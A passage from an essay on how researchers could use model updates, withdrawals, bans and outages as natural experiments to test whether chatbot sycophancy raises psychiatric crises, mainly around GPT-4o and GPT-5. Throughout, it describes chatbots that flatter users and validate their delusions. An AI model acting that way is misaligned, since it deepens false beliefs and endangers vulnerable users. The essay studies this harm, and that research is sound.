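|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 12 | 4 million | 16 days |
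| 50% | 39 | 13 million | 53 days |
| 20% | 215 | 74 million | 295 days |

These figures are optimistic. If only a fifth of the people covered by a health system used ChatGPT, a doubled risk among them would raise the overall rate by 20%. To detect that increase, the researchers would need records on 74 million people instead of 4 million.

Delay makes the task even harder, because people rarely reach a hospital on the day a delusion begins. Researchers would have to keep counting cases after the update. Suppose they counted for 30 days to catch everyone who fell ill because of those four days. A million users would have about 22 first episodes in that time even without the update, and a doubled risk over four days would add only three. The study would need about 21 million users to detect the increase.

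Enough people did use the update. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. At the pooled rate, that many people would have about 1,460 first episodes in four days. If someone could count them all as they happened, even an increase of 7% or 8% would be detectable. But the users' medical records are scattered among thousands of hospitals in many countries.

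### More common outcomes

Researchers could study fewer users if they measured a more common outcome. If psychiatric emergency visits of every kind occurred at a rate of 1,000 per 100,000 people a year, a million users would make about 110 visits in four days, and researchers could detect an increase of about 29%. A visit for panic or drunkenness is weaker evidence about delusions, but hospitals record visits and their dates whether or not anyone mentions a chatbot.

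Signs of illness in the conversations are even more common. If OpenAI's classifier flagged about 700 of a million users each week, researchers could detect an increase of about 11% in that number, but they would need the company's records.

The update reached all users just before a weekend, and the previous weekend was Easter. Emergency visits vary by day of the week and around holidays, which could distort results from such a short exposure. Researchers should therefore compare the days of exposure with the same days in many other weeks and years. If they used only the week before, they could mistake the end of the holiday for an effect of the update.

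The withdrawal provides a second test, because if the update increased emergency visits, they should fall again after April 28. Few unrelated events would cause both a rise and a fall on the right dates. The test works better for visits caused by brief crises than for delusions, which can continue long after the replies that encouraged them have stopped.

### Memory and news coverage in the same month

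Even a clear rise in crises that week would be hard to attribute to validation, because the update combined several changes and ChatGPT began using memory across conversations in the same month. A chatbot that remembers a user's theory about his neighbors can return to it the next day, which might strengthen the theory even if the chatbot is no more agreeable than before.

The version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, which weakens the comparison. If both versions validated most delusions, switching between them would change little for users, and a study could find no effect even if validation were harmful.

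News coverage affects who gets counted. The withdrawal was widely reported, which gave families who had worried about a relative's chatbot use an explanation for it. Clinicians who read the coverage may also have started asking patients about chatbots. Because the exposure and the publicity began within days of each other, a count of notes mentioning ChatGPT would be a poor outcome measure for this natural experiment.

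A count of all psychiatric admissions is much less sensitive to news coverage than a count of clinical notes that mention ChatGPT, because someone who is dangerously manic will usually be admitted regardless. Researchers could plot both. If notes mentioning ChatGPT rose in May 2025 but total admissions for psychosis did not, the simplest explanation would be that clinicians had started asking patients about it.

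### The launch of GPT-4o and the switch to GPT-5

Changes that last for months avoid the problem of a four-day window. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 137,154 posts from the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using it for mental health support and about emotional attachment to it began to increase steadily soon after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers also developed a monitoring method that could have detected the rise in emotional engagement by October 2024, about six months before OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update. Their university classified the work as not involving human subjects.

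The timing is suggestive, but Dai and colleagues' method makes it look more precise than it is. For each topic, they fitted a trend line that could bend only on the dates of 12 major model releases. If interest in AI therapy grew because of news stories or word of mouth, the line could still bend only at one of those releases. They call their method a simplified interrupted time series and do not make causal claims. They also point out that people post about what seems worth posting, so the number of posts can change faster than the number of people using ChatGPT as a therapist.

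On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. This change was potentially better for studying validation than the April update because it was meant to last and may have reduced validation. The size of any reduction is uncertain because the clinicians who found fewer undesired replies from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o reviewed a version that OpenAI had updated in early October, not the August release. If the August version validated fewer false beliefs, and validation causes crises, crises should have become less common among ChatGPT users after its release.

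*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) examined the switch with an interrupted time series of 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a forum for people with AI partners. A daily score of how positive the words were rose by 0.00017 per day before the switch and fell by 0.00033 per day afterward, with little immediate change at the switch itself. Words expressing a sense of control followed a similar pattern. Posts about model changes became more common, and people shared fewer pictures and creative prompts.

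Their sample makes this pattern hard to interpret. Reddit's system returns at most 1,000 posts per request, so between October and December 2025 the team collected the forum's highest-rated and newest posts, then added more by looking up the users it had found. The newest posts would mostly date from after the switch, while older posts were more likely to be in the sample because they were popular. If popular posts are more cheerful, with more wedding pictures and fewer complaints, the forum's mood would seem to decline even if it had not.

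Lee and colleagues also had no comparison forum. They argue that the release probably caused the other shifts too, because talk about model changes jumped when it happened. The jump shows that people noticed the switch, but not why the forum's mood kept changing over the following months, when OpenAI made further changes and journalists were writing about AI relationships.

The study measured how people reacted to losing a partner they liked, so it has the same limitation as the study of disruptions. Some of them preferred the new model, including one who described a companion as "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". A safer chatbot could make the members of a forum sadder and still reduce the number who are hospitalized.

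### What changed along with the model

GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in more than how often it validated false beliefs. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, gave three OpenAI models the same 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic and self-harm, five times each. A language model scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. Empathy scores were nearly the same for GPT-4o (8.73) and GPT-5-mini (8.83), a smaller version of GPT-5. GPT-5-mini scored higher than GPT-4o for recognizing a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but lower for avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70).

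The scripts did not adapt to the replies, and the researchers did not test the full GPT-5 that many ChatGPT users received. Still, the result shows why a fall in suicide attempts after August 2025 could not simply be credited to less validation. The new model might have detected danger sooner and sent more people to a doctor.

OpenAI soon gave paying users GPT-4o again after they protested, and in September it began sending some sensitive conversations to other models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health and would relax those limits, according to the timeline in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to delusional users. Researchers therefore had only about a month in which most users had GPT-5 and the other safeguards had changed little.

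A month would be long enough to detect a 20% fall in first episodes if researchers had records on about eight million ChatGPT users. Researchers could also use the return of GPT-4o, by comparing everyone who had a paid account before August with everyone who had a free one. They should not compare people who chose GPT-4o with people who stayed on GPT-5, because the people most attached to GPT-4o were the most likely to go back to it.

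### Character.AI's limits on users under 18

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats by late November, and limited them to two hours a day until then. The company was under legal and regulatory pressure after the suicide of a 14-year-old user, so its decision was largely related to mental health. But the timing did not depend on how any other teenager was feeling that month, so the change can still serve as a natural experiment.

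The age limit also provides a comparison group, because users aged 18 and 19 kept their access and lived through the same news, school holidays and exam season. Researchers could compare the change in psychiatric visits among users aged 16 and 17 with the change among those aged 18 and 19. People lie about their age online, and some of the younger group would have moved to other apps, so the comparison would underestimate the effect of stopping altogether.

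Hospital records do not show who uses Character.AI, so researchers relying on them alone would have to look for a change among all teenagers. If 350,000 American teenagers had been regular users, they would be less than 2% of the roughly 21 million Americans aged 13 to 17. Even if losing access halved their risk of a crisis, the rate in the whole age group would fall by less than 1%. Researchers would need the company's help to find its former users, or a survey that already follows teenagers would have to ask about the app.

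The ban would also mix the effect of losing a companion with any benefit of using it less. Do and colleagues describe another Character.AI change that is better suited to studying the effect of replies. The company gave teenagers a version that restricted romantic, mature and other sensitive conversations but let them keep chatting. Comparing these teenagers with slightly older users would test the effect of the replies more than the effect of access. It would still not test the effect of validating delusions, because the company mainly restricted other content.

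### Outages and a national block

Outages have the best timing for a natural experiment because server failures are unrelated to users' mental health. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* (2026) treats a worldwide ChatGPT outage in December 2024 as a natural experiment. It describes frustration, humor, anxiety and ways of coping in Reddit discussions. These reactions suggest how people depend on ChatGPT, but the study was qualitative and did not estimate the outage's effect on users' health.

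An outage removes all use for a few hours, so it cannot isolate the effect of validation. It is also too short for a study of psychosis, because a million users would have about 0.12 first episodes in four hours. Researchers could instead use outages to study something that changes within a night, such as sleep. Across many outages that began late in the evening, they could check whether heavy users who wore sleep trackers went to bed earlier than on other nights. Users who switched to a different chatbot would make the effect look smaller.

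A much longer interruption came in spring 2023, when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection regulator objected to how it handled personal information. About 50 million Italian adults would have around 1,000 first psychotic episodes in that time, enough to detect a fall of about 9%. But few people used ChatGPT heavily so soon after its launch. If 2% of adults did, and heavy use doubled their risk, the block would have reduced the national total by only about 2%. A similar block today would be far more informative because more people use ChatGPT heavily.

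### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

A study of Facebook shows how useful a product's staged release can be to researchers. Facebook opened at Harvard in 2004 and spread to other colleges over the next two years. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combined the dates it reached each college with a national survey of students' health that began before Facebook existed.

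Their method extends difference-in-differences to many starting dates:

mental health = college effect + survey-date effect + β × (Facebook available at the college)

The college effect removes lasting differences between colleges, and the survey-date effect removes the influence of anything that happened to all students at the same time. For example, exams or a national crisis in spring 2005 could have made students more anxious at colleges both with and without Facebook. When ChatGPT changes worldwide all at once, there is no group of users without the change to compare against.

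Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations on a combined index, and that more students said poor mental health had harmed their academic work. *Using social media may be hazardous to your mental health* (Todesco, 2022) reports that the decline in mental health corresponds to a 9% increase in depression and a 12% increase in generalized anxiety disorder. Braghieri and colleagues also found some evidence that students felt worse because they compared themselves unfavorably with others.

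The main problem in studies of users is that a student might join Facebook because she is lonely. This design addresses that problem because she does not decide when Facebook reaches her college. Braghieri and colleagues included everyone at a college in their comparison, even students who never joined. Their estimate is therefore the effect of having Facebook on campus, including any effect on students who were left out.

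However, Facebook did not choose colleges at random. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a commentary on the study, pairs Harvard with Suffolk County Community College in its title. Students' mental health at such different colleges might have followed different trends even without Facebook, which would violate the parallel-trends assumption.

The calculation can also go wrong if the effect grows over time. Suppose Facebook raises a college's depression rate by one percentage point in its first term there, by a total of two points by the second term and by a total of three by the third. One college gets Facebook two terms before another. When the second college gets it, the depression rate there rises by one point, but the rate at the first college also rises by one point, as the effect there grows from two points to three. Subtracting one change from the other gives zero, although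 Facebook harmed students at both colleges. Newer methods avoid this by using only colleges without Facebook as the comparison group, and Braghieri and colleagues report results from several of these methods.

The commentary also objects that the early site had profiles and friends but no feed or general photo sharing, so the result may not apply to social media today. Findings about chatbots would go out of date even faster. By the time researchers had analyzed the effect of GPT-4o, most people were using something else.

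Chatbot companies already release features in stages. When OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to past conversations in April 2025, it first left out the EU, Britain and several other European countries. Researchers could compare changes in psychiatric admissions between places that got the feature early and places that got it later. They would need countries with similar trends before the release and consistent record-keeping throughout. Staggering a release among randomly chosen cities or regions would be better, and would require little extra work from a company that already planned to release the feature gradually.

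### Looking for a change in clinical records

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether psychiatric admissions changed when a chatbot changed. The closest is the Vanderbilt study, in which Bergson and colleagues noted that 24 of their 28 cases came after the launch of GPT-4o. They found fewer than one case a month, which is too few to fit a trend before and after a given date, and they could only find cases where clinicians had mentioned AI in their notes. The same hospital could instead count every admission for psychosis or mania each week, whether or not the notes mention chatbots.

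Such a study would need a large population because most patients are not heavy chatbot users. If 10% of adults use chatbots heavily and a new model raises their risk by 50%, the overall rate rises by 5%. Detecting that increase would take more than 3,000 expected cases, or about a year of records on 12 million adults. Countries with national health registers could provide these records.

Over a whole year, though, other changes could easily hide or imitate the effect. A drift like the one in southeast London before ChatGPT existed could produce a 5% rise in two years. Comparing age groups would help, because a rise caused by a new model should be largest among the people who use chatbots most and should begin soon after the release.

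Researchers could learn more by studying many changes together. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year. Some versions probably validated false beliefs more than the ones they replaced, and others less. Researchers could adapt Do and colleagues' hierarchical model by replacing the type of disruption with the change in how often each new version validated false beliefs. If admissions repeatedly rose after a more validating version and fell after a less validating one, neither growing chatbot use nor a single wave of news coverage would explain the pattern well.

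Morrin and colleagues likewise want future monitoring to relate reported harms to the release dates of models. Researchers would need the date of every change and a measure of how each version behaves. OpenAI admitted that its release notes for GPT-4o contained too little information, and it has promised to announce even subtle updates. A research group could run a test such as *DelusionEval* on every new version and publish the scores with their dates. It would have to run the test promptly, because outsiders usually cannot test a version after the company withdraws it.
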